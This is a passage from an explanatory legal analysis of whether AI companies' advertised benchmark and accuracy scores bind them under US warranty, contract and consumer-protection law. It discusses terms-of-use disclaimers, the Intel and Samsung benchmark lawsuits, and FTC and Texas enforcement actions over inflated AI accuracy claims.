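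A subscriber whose contract falls outside Article 2 can still rely on contract law. A promise in a service contract is binding, and the official comments to section 2-313 leave room for courts to recognise warranties outside sales contracts. But the subscriber can't count on the code's presumption that the seller's statements are part of the deal, or on its implied warranties. The subscriber has to show that the advertisement became a term of the contract, and the terms of use usually disclaim warranties and include an entire-agreement clause.

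### Free users and other companies' customers

Under the code, a sale is a transfer of ownership for a price. Someone who uses a free chatbot pays no price, so there is no sale, and it is hard to identify a bargain that includes the score. The user could argue that personal data or attention is the price, but that argument would be new, and the question about goods is also unsettled. Free users have better prospects under consumer protection law. If they later pay for an upgrade, any score they saw beforehand can be part of the bargain for that purchase.

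A warranty claim can also fail because the buyer has no contract with the company that published the score. For example, a clinic might see a developer's exam score for a model, then buy a medical AI assistant built on that model from a separate software firm. Lawyers call the missing contract between the clinic and the developer a lack of privity, and states differ on when it defeats a warranty claim.

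Phone buyers' warranty claims against manufacturers have sometimes survived attempts to dismiss them. In *Shane Galitski et al v. Samsung Telecommunications America LLC*, people who had bought allegedly defective Galaxy S phones from Sprint and Verizon sued Samsung in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas. The judge dismissed only part of their case in 2013, and in 2014 refused to dismiss one buyer's remaining express and implied warranty claims.

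The clinic could also sue the software firm if the firm repeated the score in its sales pitch. OregonLaws notes a 1977 Oregon decision, *Autzen v. Taylor Lumber Sales*, which held that a seller who brings a third party's statement into the bargaining can be bound by it. A firm that copies a developer's benchmark table into its own brochure may therefore be warranting results it never checked.

### What a breach is worth

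The usual compensation for breach of warranty is the difference between the value of the goods as promised and their value as delivered:

$$D = V_{\text{promised}} - V_{\text{delivered}}$$

Suppose a small law firm pays $100 a month for a tool that the seller advertised as "98% accurate at finding missing clauses", but the tool finds only 90%. Experts testify that a tool with 98% accuracy is worth $120 a month and one with 90% is worth $70. The firm's loss is the difference, $50 a month or $600 over a year. The price it paid doesn't affect this amount, so a firm that had negotiated a discount to $80 would also get $600.

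If the seller had advertised only "scored 98% on our internal test", and the tool had scored 98%, there would be no breach and no compensation. Even a false score might bring the firm very little compensation. If a model advertised as scoring 297 on an exam had really scored 290, the firm would have to show that buyers pay more for those seven points.

The larger losses are often consequences of the tool's errors, such as a missing clause that might cost the firm's client $50,000. The code lets buyers recover such losses if the seller had reason to foresee them, but sellers usually exclude them in their terms. The firm must also tell the seller about the problem within a reasonable time, or it loses its remedy. A consumer whose $20-a-month subscription is worth 10% less than promised has a claim of $24 a year, and is unlikely to sue except as part of a large group.

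### The Intel and Samsung cases

The closest precedents are two group lawsuits over the benchmark scores of computer chips and phones. Breach of warranty was not among the claims that went forward in either case.

*Janet Skold, et al. vs. Intel Corporation* summarises a lawsuit over the Pentium 4 processor, which Intel released in November 2000. Buyers alleged that the chip had scored badly on existing tests, so Intel secretly wrote new ones, WebMark 2001 and SYSmark 2001, and passed them off as the work of an independent body called BAPCo. They also alleged that Intel paid software companies to tune their programs so that the chip would score better, and that Hewlett-Packard (HP) promoted the scores while helping to conceal where they came from. Gibbs Mura's *Intel and HP Pentium 4 Class Action Lawsuit*, written by the buyers' lawyers, adds an allegation that Intel disabled features of the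 older Pentium III to make the Pentium 4 look better by comparison. The buyers said the inflated scores let Intel charge more for the chip, and that computer makers passed the extra cost on to them.

Intel and HP denied wrongdoing. Intel maintained that the tests fairly measured the chip, according to the legal notice in PR Newswire's *You might be eligible for $15 cash if you bought a computer* (2014). The case began in 2004, and the parties spent years disputing whether the buyers could sue as a group. They settled in 2014, the day before trial was due to start.

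The settlement left out Illinois residents. In *Barbara's Sales, Inc. v. Intel Corp* (2007), buyers argued that the name "Pentium 4" implied the best and fastest processor. The Illinois Supreme Court refused to let them sue as a group, and Arnold & Porter (2007) reports that the court also found the advertising to be puffery. A name is much vaguer than a published score, so the ruling is a weak guide to cases where a company advertises "297". *Intel Dodges Class Action Over Benchmark Practices* (Bricketto, 2011) reports that Intel also won the dismissal of a separate California case over benchmarking programs in 2011.

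Daniel Norcia bought a Samsung Galaxy S4 at a Verizon store in May 2013. That summer, the website AnandTech found code in the phone, containing the word "BenchmarkBooster", that made it run faster when it detected certain benchmark apps. Norcia sued Samsung, alleging that the company had rigged the phone to get record-breaking scores that it couldn't match in normal use.

In *Norcia v. Samsung Telecommunications America, LLC* (2015), Judge James Donato of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the misrepresentation claims because programming a phone isn't a statement to consumers. Samsung had programmed the phone, but reviewers had run the benchmark apps and published the results. Donato allowed Norcia to revive the claims if he found that Samsung had supplied claims to reviewers. He let most of the claims that Samsung had wrongly kept silent proceed, because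 ordinary buyers could not easily have discovered the code.

Section 2-313 also requires a statement by the seller, so Norcia would have struggled to prove a warranty based on the benchmark scores. AI developers usually publish their scores in their own launch posts, which removes that difficulty.

The two settlements, the second taken from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Norcia v. Samsung Telecommunications America, LLC* (2021), show what an inflated score was worth to the people who bought the product:

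| | Intel Pentium 4 | Samsung Galaxy S4 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment per valid claim | $15 | Up to $10 |
| Justification for the amount | About 10% of the $160 chip price | Half the $20 cost of the chip |
| Estimated number of buyers covered | 3.3 to 4.7 million | 367,000 |
| Claims received | 38,076 by late December 2014 | 7,468 |
| Buyers' lawyers | Up to $16.45 million, including costs | $840,000, plus about $101,000 in costs |
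| Other terms | $4 million in computer products or funds for Teach for America, a charity | Three-year ban on score-boosting software in new phones; rest of the $2.8 million fund to a Berkeley law clinic |

At $15 each, the Intel claims received by late December came to about $571,000, although buyers had until April 2015 to file more. The Samsung claims came to at most about $75,000, so the law clinic stood to receive roughly $1.6 million. Donato accepted $10 as fair partly because the alleged boost was only 10 or 11 milliseconds. These are negotiated sums rather than court findings, but the method resembles the warranty formula, with part of the chip's price used as an estimate of the lost value.

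Donato also discussed an earlier case that is closer to an AI company's usual position. Best Buy had advertised a Toshiba laptop with a battery life of "up to 3.32 hours". The buyer alleged that the figure came from a benchmark called MobileMark 2007, which ran with the screen at 20% to 30% of normal brightness and the Wi-Fi off. The court rejected the argument that only the companies knew about these conditions, because Best Buy's website had named the test and *Newsweek* had criticised it months before the purchase. OpenAI could likewise argue that it was not alone in knowing the conditions behind GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, since it disclosed the special harness in a footnote and the press explained it within days.

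But that argument was about concealment, whereas a warranty claim would depend on what Best Buy had promised. "3.32 hours on MobileMark 2007" reports a test result, while "up to 3.32 hours" of battery life describes the laptop, though "up to" weakens that description.

### AI scores in court

No American court appears to have ruled on whether an AI model's benchmark score is an express warranty, and few recent lawsuits come close to raising the issue. The plaintiff in *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026) pleads product liability, negligence and unfair competition, but not breach of warranty. A paying ChatGPT subscriber who sued OpenAI in July 2026 does allege that the company misrepresented what its product could do. But according to the Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026), the breach of contract claim rests on an agreement that the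 chatbot purported to sign during a conversation.

The nearest case is *Kahn v Anthropic PBC* (2026), in which a Claude subscriber who upgraded to the "Max 5x" plan and then to "Max 20x" is suing over how much extra use those names mean. Anthropic replied that its terms clearly referred to extra use per session and would not have misled a reasonable consumer, according to Mealey's *Anthropic* (2026). The dispute is about how much customers can use the model rather than how capable it is, but "20x" raises the same difficulty as "98% accurate" because the two sides disagree about what the advertised number measures.

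## Can terms of use take the promise back?

Subscribers have to accept terms of use before they can use a chatbot, and in those terms the developer disclaims almost any promise about its accuracy. Whether the terms cancel the promise made by advertising a benchmark score depends mostly on how specific the advertisement was and whether the complaint comes from a customer or a public authority.

### What subscribers agree to

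In OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), consumers accept that "Output may not always be accurate". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) contain a blunter warning, that outputs may be materially wrong even when their detail makes them look right. Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) are general terms for its services and disclaim any warranty of accuracy. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, found substantial variation among five developers' terms, and these three also differ in ways that matter to a dissatisfied customer:

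| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 8 October 2025 | 30 July 2026 |
| Checking the output | User must evaluate it before using or sharing it | User should confirm it independently | No general duty to check |
| Supply | "As is" | "As is" and "as available" | "As is" |
| Professional advice | Output is no substitute for it | No reliance on Claude for investment advice | No reliance for medical, legal or financial advice |
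| Most a user can recover | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater |
| Disputes | Individual arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days | San Francisco courts | Santa Clara County courts |
| Clause making the terms the whole agreement | Yes | Yes | No |

After a year at $20 a month, a subscriber could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or Google and $120 from Anthropic. All three companies also exclude consequential losses, such as the cost of a missed clause. Google makes an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

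Arbitration is a private hearing in place of a court case. OpenAI's users give up group lawsuits as well, though they can still take individual claims to small claims court. The ban on group lawsuits matters most to subscribers whose losses are too small to be worth pursuing alone. If 25 or more people with the same lawyers bring similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration company handles them in batches of up to 50. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode a California rule against many waivers of group claims.

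The companies' marketing is more confident than their terms. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI offered "Stronger clinical answers, everywhere teams work" in *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*. Under its *Service Terms*, users of the same product must always verify its information and must not rely "primarily or solely on the output" in decisions about a patient. Anthropic lists legal, healthcare and financial services among Claude's uses in the menu at the foot of its consumer terms. Google DeepMind publishes tables of its models' scores on tests such as Humanity's Last Exam.

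None of these pairs is a strict contradiction. A product can give better clinical answers than its predecessor and still need checking. Anthropic's legal and financial products are for businesses, which accept different terms. A conflict is more likely when the advertisement contains a number.

### What a disclaimer can cancel

Section 2-316 of the Uniform Commercial Code makes implied warranties easy to disclaim, unlike express ones. According to the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Exclusion or Modification of Warranties*, written disclaimers of merchantability and of fitness for a particular purpose must be conspicuous, and the first must mention the word "merchantability". A disclaimer of fitness must also be in writing. The words "as is" usually exclude both warranties. The terms contain paragraphs in capitals to make the disclaimers conspicuous. Google tells its users that the law requires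 capitals, but the code requires only that a reasonable person ought to notice the text, and capitals are one way to achieve that.

An express warranty is harder to withdraw. The court first tries to read the seller's promise and the disclaimer as consistent. If it can't reasonably do so, the disclaimer is "inoperative". The drafters thought a buyer shouldn't lose a specific promise to a standard clause that nobody bargained over.

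Whether the terms of use can take back a marketing claim depends on the wording of both. "Scored 297 on the bar exam" is consistent with "we do not warrant accuracy", because the first reports a past test and the second concerns future answers. "98% accurate" is consistent with a warning that output may not always be accurate, since it implies that 2% of output is wrong. It conflicts with a refusal to warrant any accuracy at all, so if the claim is a warranty, it should override that refusal. "Hallucination-free" conflicts with both the warning and the refusal.

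Liability caps follow separate rules. Section 2-719 lets a seller limit what a buyer can recover, even for breach of an express warranty, so a subscriber could prove that "98% accurate" was a binding promise and still receive no more than a few months' fees. A court can refuse to enforce an unconscionable limit, and limits on consequential damages for personal injury from consumer goods are presumed unconscionable.

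### The whole-agreement clause

Section 2-316 protects express warranties, subject to the parol evidence rule in section 2-202. Under this rule, neither side can use an earlier promise, spoken or written, to contradict a written contract that both meant to be final. If they also meant the contract to be complete, an earlier promise can't add to it either. Companies include a whole-agreement clause to show that the contract is complete.

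A subscriber might read "98% accurate" in a launch post, then accept terms that disclaim warranties and give no accuracy figure. If a court treats the post as part of the contract, the accuracy claim overrides the disclaimer. If a clause making the written terms the whole agreement excludes the post, the subscriber has no express warranty to enforce and could lose without the court deciding whether the tool was 98% accurate.

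One of several ways round the clause is to argue that the subscriber never meant the terms to be the complete agreement. Birhane (2026), a study of six generative AI services from an EU consumer's point of view, notes that people don't understand terms of use well and may be surprised by their implications. But a US court may give more weight to the clause than to whether anyone read it.

The contract may also refer to statements made elsewhere. Under Anthropic's terms, the order process describes the content and features of a subscription. A customer could therefore argue that a capability figure on the order page is part of the agreement. Anthropic could reply that it reserves the right to change those features.

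The rule covers only promises made before or alongside the written contract. It does not cover a score published after the customer subscribed, but the customer would have to show that the score modified the contract.

The rule also doesn't keep out evidence of fraud. All three companies choose California law, and in *Riverisland* (2013) the California Supreme Court allowed evidence of fraudulent promises that contradicted the written contract. This helps a subscriber whose provider invented a score, but not one whose provider made an honest scoring mistake.

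A buyer can also sue under consumer protection statutes. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act covers misleading advertisements even if they aren't terms of the contract, and any waiver of its protections is void. But some courts have held that software is neither a good nor a service under the act. Vermont's version of section 2-316, reproduced in FindLaw's *Exclusion or modification of warranties*, makes disclaimers of implied warranties unenforceable for "consumer goods and services". To use this rule, a Vermont subscriber would have to persuade a court to apply Vermont law rather than California law. The rule also doesn't cover express warranties, so it would help someone whose chatbot was generally unfit for use more than someone relying on a score.

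### The Magnuson-Moss Act

The federal Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act of 1975 also restricts disclaimers. A company that gives a consumer a written warranty cannot disclaim the implied warranties entirely, although it can limit how long they last if it labels the written warranty "limited". A consumer who wins can usually recover legal fees, which makes small claims more practical. However, a group lawsuit under the act in federal court must have at least 100 named plaintiffs and $50,000 in dispute.

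The act covers consumer products, which it defines as tangible personal property normally used for personal, family or household purposes. A laptop qualifies, but a chatbot subscription probably doesn't, because it gives the buyer nothing tangible. Software on a disc or preinstalled on a device is harder to classify.

A benchmark score would usually not meet the act's definition of a written warranty either. The company must promise that the product is free of defects, that it will meet a specified level of performance over a specified period, or that the company will repair, replace or refund it. "Scored 90% on a medical licensing exam" makes none of these promises. "At least 95% accurate for 12 months, or your money back" would probably qualify if it came with a physical product.

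The act matters most when a device includes an AI assistant. If a phone comes with a one-year limited warranty, the maker can't disclaim the implied warranty of merchantability for that year. A buyer whose phone barely works because of its assistant has a reasonable claim, but a buyer whose assistant scores below the advertised figure would need an express warranty.

### Why fine print does not cure a headline

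The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, isn't a party to the terms of use, so whole-agreement clauses, liability caps and arbitration clauses don't restrict its cases. It also doesn't have to prove a breach of contract. It considers the overall impression an advertisement leaves on reasonable consumers. In its 1983 policy statement on deception, the FTC said that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may glance only at the headline.

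Under the FTC's 2013 guidance on online advertising, a company can use a disclosure to qualify a claim that would otherwise mislead, but not to correct a false one. For example, "98% accurate", followed immediately by "on 50 short English-language leases", may be acceptable if the test supports it. If the tool really scored 90%, a footnote would not make the claim acceptable.

A qualifying disclosure must be "clear and conspicuous". In its orders against individual companies, the FTC defines this as difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. Online, the disclosure must be unavoidable, so a company can't put it behind a link. If the claim is in a video's soundtrack, the disclosure must be audible too. Nothing else in the advertisement may contradict it. The 2013 guidance advises companies to put the disclosure as close as possible to the claim.

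A warning in the terms of use will normally fail this test, because people see the advertisement long before they reach the terms, if they read them at all. The warning is also too general, since a reader can't learn from "Output may not always be accurate" that the 98% came from 50 short leases. Even a notice on the screen may change people's behaviour very little, as the experiments on chatbot warnings found.

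The FTC sometimes makes a company correct a claim by contacting its customers directly. National Law Review's *Litigation Minute* (2025) describes the FTC's August 2025 order against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado had to notify customers that, in the FTC's view, the company lacked proof for its accuracy claims.

### The developers' case

Developers have a good reason not to warrant accuracy in general, which is that a general-purpose tool doesn't have a single accuracy. Suppose a chatbot is right on 98% of email summaries and 60% of difficult tax questions. Someone who asks for nine summaries for every tax question gets 94.2% right answers:

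$$0.9 \times 98\% + 0.1 \times 60\% = 94.2\%$$

Someone with the opposite mix gets 63.8%. The developer doesn't know in advance what either will ask, and neither figure would be an honest promise to both.

Developers do tell users about these limits, in plainer terms than most. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), which covers OpenAI's October 2025 change to its usage policies, the lawyer Brenda Leong argues that people bear some responsibility for understanding that a machine is not their lawyer or doctor. Another lawyer, Oliver Roberts, doubted that such terms would be a sufficient defence. A company that charges $20 a month, or nothing, could hardly insure every decision its users make, and Anthropic says in its terms that it would not offer the service without the limits on liability.

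These are good arguments for disclaiming a general warranty, but they don't justify advertising a general accuracy figure. If a chatbot has no single accuracy rate, the company has no basis for calling it "98% accurate" without naming the task. The developers' argument is much stronger for a company that advertised only "scored 297 on the bar exam", because that claim is consistent with a warning that the exam result isn't a promise about anyone's legal problem.

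OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) similarly bar companies from building tools that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Companies also may not imply that the AI itself holds professional credentials. A legal start-up that used a model's bar exam score to claim "our AI is a qualified lawyer" would therefore break OpenAI's rules, even if the contract with its own customers allowed the claim.

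### Contracts that include an accuracy level

A model has no single accuracy, but a business can solve this problem by naming the task in its contract. Standard business terms don't do this. Anthropic's terms for schools make the customer responsible for judging whether outputs suit its purposes, and require it to warn its own users to check facts. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* shows three software contracts that pass the same warning on to the next buyer. A clinic that buys software under such a contract may have no promise of accuracy from anyone.

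A buyer with enough bargaining power can ask for an accuracy level, an acceptance test before the main payment is due, and a refund or price reduction if the tool falls short. For a tool that finds missing clauses in contracts, the accuracy level might be "finds at least 95% of the missing clauses in the buyer's own files, as marked by two lawyers". The number of clauses in the test and the pass mark should be chosen as carefully as the percentage.

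If a test has 100 missing clauses and a pass mark of 95, a tool that finds 95% of missing clauses on average would fail about 38% of the time by chance. Lowering the pass mark to 92 lets this tool pass about 94% of the time, but a tool that finds only 90% on average would then pass about a third of the time. With 500 missing clauses and a pass mark of 93%, the 95% tool passes about 98% of the time and the 90% tool about 1%. Marking 500 clauses costs more, but makes the two sides much less likely to argue about whether a result was luck.

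Models change during a contract, so the buyer should also ask for a new test after each major update, or the right to stay on the tested version. The promised accuracy and the test should appear in the signed contract or in a schedule it incorporates. The whole-agreement clause then protects the buyer too, because the seller can't rely on a salesperson's earlier remark that 95% was only a target.

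Even a negotiated contract may limit the buyer to a refund. Under section 2-719, the buyer regains the code's ordinary remedies if that exclusive remedy "fails of its essential purpose", for example because the seller refuses to pay. A refund of a year's fees may be much less than the cost of one missed clause, so a buyer worried about larger losses should negotiate the liability cap as well as the accuracy level.

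## When is a benchmark claim deceptive under US law?

Deception law protects free users and people who only saw an advertisement, whereas an accuracy level in a signed contract protects only the buyer who negotiated it. The main federal rule is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Most of what we know about how it applies to AI comes from the FTC's complaints and settlements, because few companies have fought these cases to a judgment. A settlement shows what the FTC objects to, but a court might judge some of the same claims differently.

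### What the FTC has to show

In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) set out a three-part test. A company must have said, omitted or done something likely to mislead consumers. The FTC judges this from the point of view of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. The statement, omission or practice must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people choose or do. The FTC doesn't have to show that the advertisement actually fooled anyone.

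If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one. "Scores 90% on a medical licensing exam" may be literally true, but if reasonable readers also take it to mean that the chatbot gives sound advice about their symptoms, the company has made an implied claim that it must also be able to support. The company isn't responsible for unreasonable readings. The FTC's example is someone who believes that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

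Whether a benchmark claim is deceptive depends partly on its audience. The FTC judges an advertisement for doctors by what doctors know, and one for terminally ill people by how it would affect them. The same score is therefore less legally risky in technical documentation for programmers than in a television commercial.

The FTC can often identify an implied claim from the advertisement itself, for instance from which phrases appear next to each other. Otherwise it needs outside evidence, such as a survey. Researchers could show one group the advertisement with the score and another group the same advertisement without it, then ask both what the product can do. If 60% of the first group and 40% of the second said it could safely advise on symptoms, the score would have raised that share by about 20 percentage points. The FTC doesn't have to show that an advertisement misled most buyers.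 In *Firestone* (1973), a tyre advertising case, a federal appeals court wrote that it would find it hard to overturn the FTC if an advertisement had misled 10% or 15% of buyers.

Materiality is rarely hard to establish. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, reasoning that a business wouldn't pay to advertise something its customers didn't care about. It usually presumes the same of claims about health, safety or a product's central characteristics. The experiments on trust found that an accuracy figure has only a modest effect on people's behaviour, but a company would need stronger evidence to rebut the presumption.

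Puffery is a defence here as well, though it can fail because of the claim's context. The FTC rejected the defence from a seller who called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the phrase, surrounded by grossly exaggerated claims, made people more likely to believe that the antenna was better than others. Calling a model "PhD-level" above a table of science scores could have the same effect.

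Omissions are harder to judge because the FTC doesn't consider all of them deceptive. It asks how important the missing information is and whether people could find it elsewhere. OpenAI's footnote about GPT-6 Astra's harness would help its defence. A company has a weaker defence if it puts its own model's score from an adapted setup beside a rival's score from a standard setup without labelling the difference, since the comparison implies that both models were tested the same way.

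### Proof before publication

An advertiser can break the law even if its claim turns out to be true, because the FTC's substantiation policy (FTC, 1984) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for any objective claim before publishing it. The theory is that a factual claim implies that the advertiser has good grounds for it, and buyers would give the claim less weight if they knew it was a guess.

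How much evidence a company needs depends on the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. A company needs far more evidence to say that its chatbot recognises heart attacks than to say that it plans good children's parties.

When an advertisement mentions evidence, as in the FTC's examples "tests prove" and "studies show," the company must have at least that evidence. The FTC's advertising guide *Dietary Supplements* gives the example of a company that claims "university studies prove" that a mineral improves athletic performance. The company must have university studies that document the benefit, and the phrase probably also implies that the studies' methods are sound. By the same logic, "tests show 90% accuracy" probably implies a competent test of the product on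 sale, with enough questions and none whose answers the model had already seen.

Applied to AI scores, the policy would require roughly this:

| Advertisement | Evidence the company should already have |
|---|---|
| "Scored 90% on a 200-question licensing exam" | A record of that test, including the model version, the setup and the marking |
| "Tests show it is more accurate than any rival" | Tests of the main rivals under matching conditions, with leads larger than the margin of error |
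| "90% accurate on health questions" | A test of the finished product on the questions its users typically ask |
| "Helps you decide when to see a doctor" | A study of people using it to decide, compared with people who don't have it |

Bean's randomised study provides the kind of evidence required in the last row, and its results would have contradicted the claim for all three chatbots tested.

A company that publishes a benchmark claim without enough evidence breaks the law even if later evidence supports the claim. Suppose a company advertises 95% accuracy in March after testing 40 questions, and a careful test on 2,000 questions in June also gives 95%. The company still broke the law in March. The FTC probably wouldn't bring a case, though, because it may consider later evidence when deciding whether a case is worth bringing. It won't delay a case to give a company time to look for evidence.

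The FTC's *Last Shill and “Test”-ament* also tells marketers to understand what a study proves before they cite it, and not to build a claim on unusually good results unless they make it very clear that they are showing the best case. Picking the highest score from 27 variants of a model raises this problem. OpenAI's note that it reports maximum scores is the sort of disclosure that helps.

### When a competitor sues

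Competitors can sue under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026), they must prove that a rival's advertising, distributed in interstate commerce, contained a factual statement that was untrue or misleading. They must also prove that the statement deceived, or tended to deceive, a substantial part of its audience on a material point, and that it injured them or is likely to. Consumers can't sue under this law, but many can sue under state law, as the iPhone buyers in Apple's proposed $250 million settlement over unreleased AI features did.

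When a competitor sues over a benchmark claim, the court presumes that the claim deceived people if it is literally false. If the claim is true but misleading, the competitor normally needs a survey or similar evidence of how buyers understood it.

A competitor suing over an advertising claim generally has to show that the claim is false or misleading, whereas the FTC can win by showing that the advertiser lacked proof. The competitor's burden is difficult to meet if only the company that built a model has evidence about its performance. But when an advertisement cites tests, courts let the competitor prove falsity by showing that the tests don't establish what the advertiser cited them for, either because they are unreliable or because they prove something else.

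*Castrol v. Quaker State* (1992), decided by the federal appeals court in New York, is an example of the second kind of failure. Quaker State advertised that tests proved its motor oil protected engines better than other leading oils. The tests showed that the oil reached the engine's parts faster after a cold start, but they didn't show less wear, because a film of oil left from the last drive protects an engine until the new oil arrives. The court upheld an order against the advertising.

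Suppose an AI company advertises that "tests show Model X is the best AI for fixing your software", citing SWE-bench Verified. A rival could accept every score and still argue that the benchmark doesn't establish how well the model performs at work. METR's study of how maintainers judged the fixes would be useful evidence for that argument. The rival could instead attack the test's reliability if the two models ran with different tools, or if their scores differed by less than the margin of error. "Model X scored higher than Model Y on SWE-bench Verified, with the same setup" would be much harder to attack, because it claims only what the test establishes.

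A competitor that wins its suit can recover the advertiser's profits, its own losses and the cost of corrective advertising. The most useful remedy may be a preliminary injunction, which can stop a campaign before trial. Marie found four launches in a single week, so a judgment two years later would come too late to matter much. A developer that sues over a rival's table must expect lawyers to examine its own tables just as carefully, which may discourage some suits.

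### Workado's 98%

The FTC's case against Workado, an Arizona company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, is the closest the agency has come to a ruling on a benchmark score. Workado advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, Claude, Bard, GPT-4 and other systems, and told customers that the tool was trained on blog posts and Wikipedia.

According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online. They trained it to detect machine-written academic text, using research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado didn't build or adjust the model, or test it on the marketing copy its customers typically submitted. It took the 98.3% figure from the students' published results on academic text.

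The students had also published results for a mixture of non-academic human and AI writing. The model's best accuracy on that text was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written pieces.

People often confuse those last two figures. The 53.2% is a detection rate, which leaves out how the model treated human writing. If both figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the share $h$ of human texts that it judged correctly follows from

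$$\frac{53.2\% + h}{2} = 74.5\%$$

which gives $h = 95.8\%$. A model like that misses nearly half of AI writing but wrongly accuses only about 4 honest writers in 100. A teacher would care most about the second number, and a marketer trying to avoid detection would care most about the first. In its April 2025 press release, the FTC described 53% as the tool's "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content, which doesn't fit the 74.5% in its own complaint. Workado's claim was far off by either figure, but it is a little awkward for the FTC to have mislabelled a metric in a case about a misleading metric.

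The FTC charged that the claim was false or misleading, or that Workado had no adequate evidence for it. Either was enough, so the FTC did not have to prove the tool's true accuracy. Someone else had run a genuine test, but this did not help Workado because the test used the wrong kind of text. Likewise, a developer's genuine benchmark score would not protect a firm that copies it into its own brochure if the benchmark did not test what the brochure claims.

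Besides the notice to customers, the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) sets out these terms:

- Workado may make claims about how well its detectors work only if they are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence, sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness".
- It must keep that evidence.
- Within a day of making a claim, it must post a statement describing the evidence on its web page for the product.

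The FTC approved the final order 3-0, on a date that Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* (2025) gives as 28 August 2025. The order lasts 20 years, with some exceptions. Its timeliness requirement would matter for any company whose model changes after the test.

The terms include no payment, which is common for a first offence. In *AMG Capital Management* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC cannot use one section of its statute to go straight to federal court for refunds. The agency can still seek money after an administrative case, but that takes longer. A company that breaks an order faces penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

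### A robot lawyer and a face recognition ranking

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The company claimed people could use it to sue for assault without a lawyer and get valid legal documents in no time. In September 2024, the FTC announced a case against it as part of Operation AI Comply, a group of actions against deceptive uses of AI. According to the FTC, DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired or retained lawyers to check the quality of its legal output. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. The final order, from January 2025, also bars it from claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has adequate evidence.

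The FTC took DoNotPay's phrase "robot lawyer" seriously because the advertisements around it promised specific legal services, even though the phrase contains no number and a company could call it a joke or puffery. DoNotPay could not have solved the problem by citing GPT-4's bar exam result, because the exam doesn't include advising a client or preparing a claim for court.

For IntelliVision, a Californian seller of face recognition software, by contrast, there was a good independent test with public results. The company advertised one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and "zero gender or racial bias". It had submitted its algorithms to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition systems. In a complaint announced in December 2024, the FTC alleged that none of these algorithms was among the 100 best that NIST had tested as of December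 2023, and that their error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth.

IntelliVision also said it had trained its software on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the training images showed only about 100,000 different people, and that the company had used software to make variants of those images. Like Martínez's repeated runs of one exam, the variants make the data look larger without adding new cases.

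Under the settlement, IntelliVision may not misrepresent its software's accuracy or how it performs for different groups, and must have competent and reliable testing to support any such claim. It must record the method, dates and results of the tests, and any information that contradicts the results. It must also record the source and number of the images, how many different people they showed and how it altered them. Judging by the gaps that Reuel and colleagues found, few benchmark announcements come with a record that complete.

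### A hallucination rate in Texas

States can bring similar cases under their own consumer protection laws. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patient records for hospital staff, and at least four large Texas hospitals had used it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that this figure and similar ones were likely inaccurate and might have deceived the hospitals, and he announced a settlement in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that it had represented the rate accurately. It paid no penalty, and the state did not publish a rate of its own.

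A claim that severe hallucinations occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 cases is very hard to support. To be 95% sure of this, a company has to check 300,000 cases and find no severe hallucinations, because the upper bound on the rate is then about 3 divided by the sample size. At five minutes per case, the review would take 25,000 hours.

It also isn't clear whether the rate is per statement or per summary. If a summary contains 50 statements, 1 error per 100,000 statements means one bad summary in every 2,000, rather than one in 100,000. The rate also depends on which errors count as "severe". A reviewer who counts a wrong dose but not a wrong admission date will report a lower rate than one who counts both. It also depends on whether errors are counted before or after hospital staff correct the text.

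Under the settlement, for five years, if Pieces advertises a metric, benchmark or similar measurement of its AI's output, it must clearly and conspicuously explain what the metric means and how it was calculated. Alternatively, it can hire an independent auditor and keep its marketing consistent with the auditor's findings. Pieces must also tell customers about the product's known limitations and any harmful uses it knows or should know of.

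These duties bind only Pieces, but they are the most direct statement by an American authority of how a company should explain an AI score. Following them would take little effort. For GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score, one sentence could explain what ARC-AGI-3 measures and another could name the harness.

### Microsoft's productivity figures

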